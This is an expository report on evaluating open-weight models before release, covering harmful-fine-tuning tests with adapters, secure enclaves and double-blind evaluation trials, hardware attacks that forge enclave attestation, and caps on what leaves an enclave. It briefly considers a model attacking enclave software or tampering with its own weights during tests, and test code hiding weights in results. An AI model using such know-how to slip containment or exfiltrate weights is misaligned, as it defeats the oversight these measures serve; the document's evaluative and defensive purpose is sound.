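A better solution is to exempt the evaluators' accounts from filtering. Charnock and colleagues treat unfiltered fine-tuning as a distinct kind of access that a developer can grant. The main risk is that someone who steals or misuses an exempt account could train a harmful version of the model on the developer's chips and use it without having the weights. Besides the usual limits on evaluators' accounts, the developer can prevent other accounts from using the versions that evaluators train.

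Exempting the accounts does not hide the data from the developer. A set of examples about making weapons is dangerous in itself, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators' training data could help someone misuse a model if it leaked. Some evaluators may refuse to upload their most sensitive examples. They could test the same method on less dangerous material, but would learn less about the risk that worries them most.

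Hidden settings can also spoil a test. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. According to Thinking Machines, adapters need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and people often get this wrong. In an experiment from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), changing only the learning rate raised the average success of harmful adapter training on one model from about 1% to 68%. If the service had fixed the learning rate at the lower value, an evaluator could have concluded that the model was very hard to corrupt. The developer should therefore let evaluators see and change the settings.

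Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so limits on speed matter too. *TamperBench* tried 40 combinations of settings for each of nine attacks, or 360 runs per model. If each run took two hours, this would take 30 days running one at a time, or three days running ten at a time. The evaluators' agreement with the developer should guarantee a minimum number of simultaneous runs, especially if paying customers use the same chips.

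Evaluators also have to trust that the server trained the right model, though they can check this later if the model is open-weight. Before the release, they can record the log-probabilities the model gives to a few hundred texts. Once the weights are public, they can run the same texts through the downloaded model, and the log-probabilities should match except for small rounding differences. They can also repeat one of their training runs. These checks come too late to affect the release, but a developer that knows about them has a strong reason not to substitute a safer model.

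### How well adapters predict the danger

Someone who downloads the weights can retrain all of them, while a service like Tinker trains only adapters. If full retraining brought out much more harmful behaviour, tests with adapters would give false reassurance.

In the most direct comparison, adapters worked almost as well as full fine-tuning. *TamperBench* used both methods to make 21 open models comply with harmful requests, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. It counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and adapters 0.81. The choice of training data made more difference, with averages ranging from 0.76 for harmful examples in other languages to 0.84 for a method that combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts.

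But all 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *TamperBench* also trained adapters on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which became about as harmful as the small ones or more so. It did not fully retrain the larger models for comparison. The scores also measure whether a model gives convincing harmful answers, not whether it has learned a difficult new skill.

Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning on more ordinary tasks, using Llama and Qwen models. Adapters did as well on small and medium-sized sets of examples when they were applied to all the main parts of the model. Adapters applied only to the attention layers, which let a model relate different parts of a text to one another, did worse. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples.

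In reinforcement learning, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt provides one bit of information (whether the answer was right or wrong), the run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model had 3 million weights, more than enough to store them. Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it tested a wide range of ranks and learning rates and reported where adapters fell short.

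Adapters fell short mainly on very large datasets. Supervised training provides much more information, very roughly one bit per token, so an adapter can run out of capacity and learn more slowly. By that estimate, learning with a 4-billion-weight adapter on the example model might begin to slow down after several billion tokens. An evaluator is unlikely to write that much training data, but a well-funded attacker could collect it, for example from a large library of biology papers.

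LoRA and full fine-tuning may also work differently even when their scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave a model's weight matrices with very different structures. Two versions that do equally well on one test might therefore behave differently on another.

Adapters are probably good enough to test whether someone could remove a model's refusals or use reinforcement learning to sharpen its existing skills. They are less reliable for predicting what an attacker could teach the model with a huge amount of new data. The developer could check this by fully retraining the model once on data the evaluators choose and letting them query the resulting model remotely. For the example model, this would take about 64 chips. If the developer can't provide them before day 30, the evaluators should report their results as a minimum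 estimate of what a downloader could achieve.

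## How a secure enclave keeps weights and test questions secret

Whether evaluators visit the developer or fine-tune the model remotely, their test questions pass through the developer's computers. A secure enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy" problem, in which developers and evaluators each need something the other wants to keep secret. The paper argues that work on giving evaluators deeper access has concentrated on developers' secrets and rarely considered those of evaluators.

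Test questions can end up in a developer's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of this in about half of the 31 models tested. Some evaluators therefore hold back their best questions. For example, OpenAI's o3 was tested on only a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, because the fully secret set would have had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

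### How the hardware protects data

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it from memory. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, this made some customers reluctant to put sensitive data in the cloud, so chipmakers developed confidential computing.

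A secure enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key for signing messages from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, an attacker could imitate the chip and the rest of the protection would fail.

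The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. No software outside the enclave can read the keys, so a cloud company that copied the memory or the disk would get only encrypted data, unless it managed to attack the chip itself.

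Large models also need graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 was the first one to support confidential computing. It works with an enclave on the main processor, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.

### How users check what is running

Encrypted memory is little use if the software inside the enclave gives the data away. The machine therefore measures each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the application, by computing a hash of it. One common method keeps a single running value m and updates it for every layer:

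m(new) = H(m(old), H(layer))

H is the hash function. Each value depends on the one before, so changing any layer changes the final value, and software that loads later cannot restore the original value.

The chip puts the measurements into an attestation report and signs the report with its private key. The report also includes a random number that the user has just sent, which shows that the operator isn't replaying an earlier report, and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user encrypts data with that public key, so only that enclave can read the data. Without the public key, the operator could show the user a genuine report from one machine and direct the data to another.

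A valid report shows which software is running, but not whether the software is safe. The chip would also sign a valid report for a program that posts the weights on a public website. Even a normal operating system would be unsuitable, because an administrator could log in after the check and change the programs. Enclaves need a modified system that blocks remote logins and tightly restricts outgoing messages.

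Users also need to connect the hash in the report to source code that someone has read. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who builds the program from the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. An evaluator without the skills to do this can rely on someone else's build. If the operator substituted different software, one honest person could expose the substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the hash.

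Users cannot rebuild the lowest layers, the chipmaker's closed firmware and microcode, so they have to trust AMD or Intel for those. But all users of the same hardware get the same code, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special version to target one user. Users can also refuse to send data to chips with outdated versions.

The developer compares the report with the values it expects and sends the weights only if everything matches. The evaluator does the same before sending the test questions. Neither has to trust the other's check, but both have to trust that the cloud company and the chipmaker are not working together against them. Trask and colleagues consider this a much safer assumption than trusting the cloud company alone.

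### Protecting two users from each other

An enclave by itself protects a user from the machine's operator. In an evaluation, two users put data into the same enclave, and they also need protection from each other.

Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle: two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program, and both check the attestation report before either enters a balance.

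This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an evaluation, the developer supplies the inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator supplies the test code. The inference code could save the questions and send them to the developer, and the test code could copy weights into the results file. The enclave would run either program exactly as written, so each side has to read and approve the other's code before anything runs.

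But the code can contain secrets too. The inference code may reveal an unusual design that the developer doesn't want competitors to copy, and the test code may reveal how the evaluator grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The list excludes functions that open a network connection or write to certain files. The other side can't see what the hidden code calculates, but knows that it can't send anything out.

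The results still have to leave the enclave, and they could contain secrets. The questions are at greater risk than the weights because they take up much less space. Suppose an evaluator asks the example model 10,000 questions and takes away 2 kilobytes of text for each answer. The results total 20 megabytes, which is 0.002% of the size of the model's weights. But a set of 1,000 questions at 500 bytes each is half a megabyte, so 20 megabytes could hold 40 copies of it. A cap on the size of the results can therefore protect the weights reasonably well, but the evaluator's best protection for the questions is to be the only one who can read the results.

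Reading new code for every test takes time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes controls on what leaves the enclave and a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements of the model's internals but not the weights. The two sides could review the interface once and use it for many tests. Evaluators would still have to get new code approved for any test the interface did not support.

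### The double-blind procedure

Trask and colleagues combine these parts into a procedure that they call double-blind evaluation. They manage it with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined that handles the exchange and approval of code. The main steps are as follows:

1. The developer provides a mock version of the model, which accepts the same commands but contains no real weights. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code. If the model works through a standard interface, the developer can simply name the interface.
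2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side pays for the machine and can switch it off, but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request an attestation report and check it.
4. The developer uploads the weights and inference code through an encrypted connection, and the evaluator uploads the questions and test code.
5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
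6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on.
7. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key. The evaluator never has a copy of the weights to delete or lose.

The uploads come before the final approval, so the weights are already inside the enclave while the developer is still reading the test code. This is safe only if the enclave blocks unapproved code from running, so the software that enforces approval needs careful review before step 4.

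An evaluator can use the mock version to find a misspelled command, but not to learn that the real model writes much longer answers than expected and runs out of room. A small trial run on the real model, with a few questions the evaluator doesn't mind revealing, would catch more of these problems.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried the approach across two organisations in 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. A researcher prepared the test on mock versions of the model and data. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before the model and questions went into the enclave.

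The trial used a public model and public data, so a leak would have revealed nothing secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. The data consisted of five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. Some accounts give the impression that Anthropic submitted one of its own secret models. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) discuss the trial under the heading "Evaluating Frontier Models with the UK AI Safety Institute" and write that the weights remained private to Anthropic, though they explain later in the same passage that both the model and the data were public.

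The trial measured how long the two organisations took to agree on a test. With everyone on the same call, they prepared, approved and ran it in 28 minutes and 3 seconds. They spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the enclave to receive the files, run the test and return the results, and the other 27 minutes or so on the agreement. They agreed quickly, but the test was about as simple as possible, and neither side had anything to lose by approving it.

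The trial also left some secrets unprotected. The researcher could see the model's design, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the "central milestone" of protecting two organisations' real secrets. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

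### The 2026 trials

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, in which both sides had something to protect. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

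The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Most members of the working groups that defined these categories had not seen the prompts.

The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's software ran the model and exchanged data with the other programs through a channel that works only within one machine, so the exchange didn't need a network connection. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its evaluation, according to a summary of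 AVERI's report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Trask and colleagues report no scores from either evaluation, so the trials show that the procedure can work, but not whether the secret prompts revealed problems that Google's own tests had missed. Trask and colleagues include staff of Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, so the paper is the participants' own account of how well the method worked.

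The trials were also easier than a test of a powerful unreleased model would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that Google had launched in 2025, and customers could already use it. The evaluators could have sent the same prompts through Google's API and received similar answers, but the enclave kept the prompts secret.

A separate test used a model much closer in size to the example model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200s and recorded its activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, describes the test. Like the 2024 trial, the test used no secret weights.

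| | 2024 trial | Google DeepMind trials, 2026 | Pour Demain's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.1 |
| Were the weights secret? | No | Yes | No |
| Test material | Five rows of public biology questions | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute | Recordings of the model's activations |
| Graphics chips | H100 | One H100 | Eight H200s |
| Published result | Time needed to agree on and run the test | The procedure worked, with no scores given | Running speed |

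### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit three ways in which the 2026 trials fell short of the standard they set out in the same paper. All three mainly affected the secrecy of the prompts.

First, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite relies on some of Google's proprietary functions, and rewriting the model to use only functions from public libraries would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted that the enclave could not check all of the hidden code against the list of permitted functions.

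Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and has had the build process externally validated. But each build includes private signing keys that outsiders don't have. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running a version Google had approved, but could not independently verify that it was built from the public source code.

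Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the ideal procedure, each side checks the chipmaker's signature for itself.

Google thus developed the model, operated the cloud, supplied the operating system and acted as the verifier. An enclave is supposed to protect the evaluator even from a dishonest operator, but here the operator also controlled much of the evidence that the protection was working. There is no sign that Google misused its position, and copying the prompts would have meant deceiving its partners in a very public project. The arrangement still gave AVERI considerably more protection than an ordinary API, where Google receives the prompts in readable form.

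The enclave's protection of the weights was tested less severely, because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud throughout and Google did not have to trust another company's machines. If a small developer rented an enclave from an independent cloud company, the evaluator would have less reason to worry about its questions, but the developer would have to rely on the enclave to protect its weights from the cloud company.

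According to Trask and colleagues, the main source of delay is now legal agreements and code review, not computing. They hope standard, automated checks will eventually remove most of this work.

### Before and after an open release

For an open-weight model, an enclave is useful only before release. After that, Trask and colleagues call private testing "trivial", because evaluators can download the weights and run their questions on machines they control.

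An evaluator could use less valuable questions before the release and run its secret ones on day 31, when the developer can no longer see them. But if the evaluator then found a danger, the developer would learn of it too late to withhold the weights. An enclave is most useful for questions that could change the decision to release and that the evaluator must keep secret. A government institute's questions about biological weapons might qualify, but a list of common jailbreaks probably wouldn't, because the evaluator could easily replace it.

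The example model's weights stop being secret on day 30, but the test questions may need to stay secret for years because the evaluator will want to use them on the developer's next model.

Some of the problems in the 2026 trials should be easier to solve for an open-weight model. Developers usually publish the code to run such a model along with its weights, or make sure that it works with public software, so they have less reason to hide the code from evaluators a few weeks before release. If the model uses only functions from public libraries, the enclave can check all of them against the permitted list. A developer with an unusual new design might still want to black out parts of the code until release.

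An enclave can also make it easier to confirm, by comparing hashes, that the developer released the model the evaluators tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the attestation covers hashes of the model, the test code and the data together with the result. The comparison works only if the developer publishes exactly the files it sent to the enclave, since even converting them to another format would change the hash. If the developer retrained the model in response to the evaluators' findings, the hashes would also differ, and readers would know that the results applied to an earlier version.

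Legal work and code review are a bigger problem for a model with a fixed release date. If they took 15 working days, the example model's evaluators would have only five to seven left for testing. But most of this work doesn't require the finished weights. The developer and evaluator can sign the agreement and review the code beforehand, and the evaluator can practise on the developer's previous open-weight model, which is a more realistic mock than an invented one. On day 1, the developer would then only have to upload the new weights and get the evaluator's approval for any code changes.

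## Attacks on enclaves, their cost and the tests they can run

In the double-blind procedure, each side sends its secrets only after checking the attestation report. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three cheap attacks that can make a false report look genuine.

### Three attacks on enclave hardware

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory and its slot. Processors encrypt what they store in memory, but on current servers the same data stored in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. An attacker who can watch or redirect the encrypted data can exploit this without breaking the encryption.

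TEE.fail is the most serious of the three attacks for AI evaluations. It works on servers with newer DDR5 memory and defeats TDX, the Intel technology that protected the main processor in the 2026 trials. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted a secret key from a fully updated Intel server and could use it to sign false attestation reports on any computer.

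They also got past Nvidia's checks without breaking the graphics chip, by presenting the attestation of a chip in a different computer as their own. They then ran programs with no protection.

A thief would struggle to copy a terabyte of weights through an interposer, but wouldn't need to with a forged attestation report. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong and upload the weights to a machine whose owner can read them.

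The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as the server's owner normally does. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

The other two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, work only on older DDR4 memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven says the attack's interposer costs less than 50 euros. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University and costs about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Both attacks defeat Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM and TEE.fail also affect SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

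| Attack | Technologies affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Keys for signing attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to protected Intel memory, and false AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |

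An interposer in a memory slot cannot reach the graphics chip's memory, which holds the weights for most of a test. Nvidia leaves that memory unencrypted and treats it as part of the chip, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). The memory's security therefore depends on how hard it is to tap.

Some attacks need no physical access, so a cloud administrator could attempt them remotely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, cites several software attacks on SEV-SNP, including RMPocalypse (2025). But chipmakers can often fix software flaws with an update, and users can refuse to send data to a chip that lacks it.

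### What the chipmakers have fixed

Chipmakers have fixed very few of the weaknesses the interposers exploit. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's newer server chips have an integrity mode that gives some protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, but Intel does not recommend it against attacks that only observe memory traffic. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about the technique behind Battering RAM, likewise calls the technique out of scope, and AMD plans no fix.

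Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

The best available defence is to accept reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure, so that a key stolen from any other processor is useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting this approach, although it is awkward for projects that let strangers' computers join. An evaluation needs only one or two servers, so the developer and evaluator can agree on them in advance. They still have to stop anyone from tampering with those servers.

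### Who hosts the machine

The danger depends mostly on who has physical access to the server. A physical attack could expose the weights if the evaluator hosts the server, or the test questions if the developer does. If a cloud company hosts it, both sides have to trust the company and everyone it lets into the building. According to SecurityWeek, the people who might carry out the Battering RAM attack include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement. Someone could also tamper with memory modules before delivery.

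An independent cloud company is usually the safest of the three. It has little use for the questions, and its business would suffer badly if customers learned it had stolen a model. This argument is weaker if the cloud company also develops the model, as Google did in the 2026 trials.

The evaluator is a safer host for the example model than for a closed model, because the example model's weights don't have to stay secret for as long as the evaluator's questions. An evaluator that thinks its questions are especially valuable could therefore reasonably ask to host the machine. However, a stolen copy of the weights would stay valuable if the developer cancelled the release.

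The two sides could also put the server in an independent data centre, in a locked cage that neither may enter alone. They could inspect the memory slots together before the test and film the cage until the enclave shuts down. This would take some organising, but the same cage could serve many evaluations.

An enclave is useful even if a determined host could break it, because it stops casual copying. A theft that might otherwise have taken one command would require deliberate effort and special equipment. But a developer that wouldn't trust an evaluator with an ordinary copy of the weights should not rely on an enclave in that evaluator's own building.

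### How much slower models run

Confidential computing hardly slows calculations inside a GPU. The delay comes from moving data and instructions between the GPU and the main processor, because everything has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Each transfer adds a fixed delay, so software that makes many small transfers slows down most.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that confidential computing reduced the speed of a model with 397 billion parameters by only 1% to 7.5% on the company's B300 chips. The test used software that Nvidia had helped adapt to confidential computing.

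*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) contains the only university figures here. The ETH Zurich group measured losses of 4% to 8% when running a small Llama 2 model on an H100, an older chip.

Other companies have tested the newer chips. *The Serialized Bridge* is by Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala. Phala sells enclave services, as does Tinfoil, Verma and Drean's company. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai.

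| Who measured it | GPUs | Model size (parameters) | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 26–35 billion | 13–27% with default settings |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% with ordinary software |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72 billion | Usually under 1% with adapted software |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight, with adapted software |
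| Nvidia | Several B300s | 397 billion | 1–7.5% with adapted software |

Companies that sell enclaves benefit from reporting small performance losses, so the large losses they report with ordinary software are believable. The smallest losses they report need more confirmation from outsiders. But Yin and Wang also found that changing a single setting removed 57% of the slowdown on one model, which supports the view that software causes most of the slowdown.

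The slowdown also depends on how the evaluator works. Verma and Drean found that, with software that was not adapted, each token took about 30% longer when the model was answering many requests at once, and more than twice as long when it was answering only a few. An automated test with thousands of questions would therefore be slowed less than a person typing prompts one by one.

A set of tests that normally takes 24 hours would take about 26 hours with Nvidia's largest loss and 39 hours with the largest loss in the table. Both delays are shorter than the days that legal work and code review can take.

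Loading the weights is also slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b with the default software, but cut this to about 8 seconds by moving many pieces in parallel. At the same rates, the example model would take about 75 minutes with the default software or 2 minutes in parallel. Neither delay matters much if the evaluator loads the model only a few times.

### Fitting a large model into an enclave

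The 2026 trials used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The example model would need at least 13 such GPUs to hold its weights, and more to process questions. Nvidia's current chips support enclaves that cover all eight GPUs in a server, so whether the model fits in one enclave depends on how much memory each GPU has.

| Server with eight GPUs | Total memory | Room for the example model? | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
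|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | No | No |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | Barely | No |
| B200 | 1,464 GB | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | About 2,290 GB | Yes, even on four GPUs | Yes |

Verma and Drean ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a successor to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, in an enclave on eight B300 GPUs, so the hardware can handle a model the size of the example. However, nobody has published a double-blind evaluation of a secret model that large.

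Running a model on several GPUs creates some new weaknesses. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results, which travel unencrypted on the H100 and H200. Someone who tapped the links between GPUs would see data derived from the questions and answers, so the weakness probably endangers the test questions more than the weights.

The B300 encrypts the links, but Yin and Wang found that the enclave's users still have to trust the host's software to set up the switches that connect the GPUs. The users can't check that software or the routes it chooses.

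Models that need more than one server are harder to evaluate in an enclave. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three times as large as the example model, so at 8 bits per weight it would not fit on eight B300s. It would fit at 4 bits, but evaluators would then be testing a compressed version, which may behave slightly differently. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, according to Asad and Grunseid, so data going to another server must take a slower route through the main processors. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many servers as the next milestone for double-blind evaluation.

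Newer hardware may remove this limit for most models. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is in production. All the slowdowns in the table above were measured on earlier chips.

### Which tests an enclave can run

| Test | How far it has got | Main difficulty |
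|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | Done with secret weights | Agreeing on the code |
| Reading internals | Done with public weights | Limits on the size of results |
| Fine-tuning | Done with public weights, mainly to measure speed | Too little memory to retrain the whole model |
| Agent tasks with tools inside the enclave | Feasible in principle | Packaging and checking the tools |
| Agent tasks on the open internet | Conflicts with the secrecy rules | Requests could carry secrets out |

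The tests best suited to enclaves are fixed question sets, because their code is short and the developer approves only the code, so the evaluator can add questions without seeking approval again. However, Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient if the evaluator is in London and the developer is in Beijing.

Fine-tuning through a remote interface can expose evaluators' training data to the developer. In an enclave, evaluators could train the model on their most sensitive examples, such as ones about biological weapons, without showing them to the developer. Shutting down the enclave would also erase the fine-tuned model, unless the two sides had agreed to store it.

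Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open models on eight GPUs to measure how much an enclave slows training. Training ran 18% to 21% slower when they retrained all of the weights and 30% to 32% slower when they trained adapters. Adapters need less computation at each step, so the fixed communication overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Most of Asad and Grunseid's training runs took 11% to 13% longer. Tinfoil has also worked with a partner on further training of Kimi K2 Thinking in an enclave, so adapter training on the example model looks feasible.

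A single server doesn't have enough memory for full retraining. Fully retraining the example model would need about 16 terabytes, roughly seven times the memory of eight B300s. Evaluators who want to compare adapters with full retraining would have to use another arrangement or wait for larger enclaves.

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to reach a goal, are even harder to run in an enclave. A web search sends the model's words to an outside company, and those words could reveal the test question. A dishonest program could also hide pieces of the weights in its requests. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its biology tests, so evaluators could not repeat those tests exactly in an enclave, which restricts outgoing messages.

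Evaluators could instead put a saved collection of web pages inside the enclave, along with a simulated company network for hacking tests. But in those tests the model would be trying to break into systems close to its own weights, and it might attack the software that keeps the weights inside the enclave. Running the tools in a second enclave would put them farther from the weights, though the two sides would have to review the connection between the enclaves.

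Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own weights or test environment, because the hash would no longer match. This would require repeated checks during the test, since a hash taken when the software loads cannot detect later changes.

Complicated tests also go wrong more often, and enclaves make errors harder to find. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints, which pause a program so that someone can inspect it. If a hacking test fails, the evaluator might have to work out the cause from a few approved error messages.

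Despite these limits, Pour Demain's design lets evaluators record and change activations, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which specialised sections of the model handle each token. In the test on GLM-5.1, ordinary use took about 7% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and recording activations took about 33% longer.

McCann-Sayles and Verma traced almost all of the extra delay to the recording tool, which forces the main processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time. They suggest using this slow method only for the layers the evaluator wants to read.

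### Limits on what leaves the enclave

A test program designed to steal weights could hide them in its results, for example by replacing the last digits of each score with pieces of the weights. The developer can check the code for this, but some of the code may be redacted.

The developer also can't read the results before they leave the enclave, as it could during an evaluator's visit, because the answers would reveal the questions. The size of the results can still be capped without anyone reading them.

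For ordinary questions, the cap can be as low as the 20 megabytes calculated earlier for 10,000 answers. A thief would need 5,000 sets of results that size to collect 100 gigabytes, the amount worth protecting under RAND's safety margin. The cap has to cover all runs together, because an evaluator might have good reasons to repeat a test hundreds of times.

Activations take up far more space. At 1.6 megabytes per token, the figure used earlier for a model with 100 layers, 20 megabytes would hold the activations for only 12 tokens. If each of the 10,000 answers were 500 tokens long, a full record would take up 8 terabytes, eight times as much as the weights.

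Evaluators can avoid some of this by doing the analysis inside the enclave. A simple probe for deception needs one number for each of the 8,000 values in a layer, or 32 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. Probes for all 100 layers would total 3.2 megabytes and a score for each answer would add 40 kilobytes, which together fit within the cap.

The method works less well when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. They often study activations in detail, notice a pattern and write new code to investigate it. In an enclave they would see only summaries, and the developer would have to approve each new piece of code. Some of their tools are also too large to take out of the enclave. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into patterns that may be easier to interpret, would have about 1.6 billion weights if it covered 100,000 patterns in one layer, which is 3.2 gigabytes at 2 bytes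 per weight.

A higher cap would allow much more of this work. Recording one layer's activations at the last token of each of the 10,000 answers would produce 160 megabytes, which is eight times the cap for text but only 0.016% of the example model's size. An evaluator could take this data away and study it for weeks, but it would be far too little to rebuild the weights.

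## Handing weights to government facilities

An evaluator with its own copy of the weights avoids the restrictions of an enclave. It can record as much data as it likes, write new code without asking the developer, and retrain the model as far as its hardware allows. But the developer loses control of that copy. Few developers would accept this from a private evaluator, but a government can offer guarded buildings, staff with security clearances, and tests based on secrets it cannot show to a company.

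### An account or a copy

Reports that a government has "access" to a model often leave out what kind. The government may only have an account that lets its staff send requests to the developer's servers, or it may hold a copy of the weights on its own machines. A cloud company can also run the model in a separate cloud reserved for government customers. The weights then leave the developer's servers, but the government does not necessarily get a copy.

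| | Account with the developer | Model in a government-only cloud | Copy on government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Developer | Usually a cloud company | Government |
| Can the developer see the test questions? | Usually | Usually not | No |
| Can evaluators retrain the model? | If the developer offers it | If the contract allows it | Yes |
| How access ends | The developer closes the account | The cloud company removes the model | The government deletes its files |

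If someone steals a copy of the weights from a government machine, the developer may not hear of it for months and can do nothing about it even then, whereas it can close an account within minutes of learning that the password was stolen.

### How a transfer works

Governments already have routines for moving sensitive files onto isolated networks, and a transfer of weights would probably follow them:

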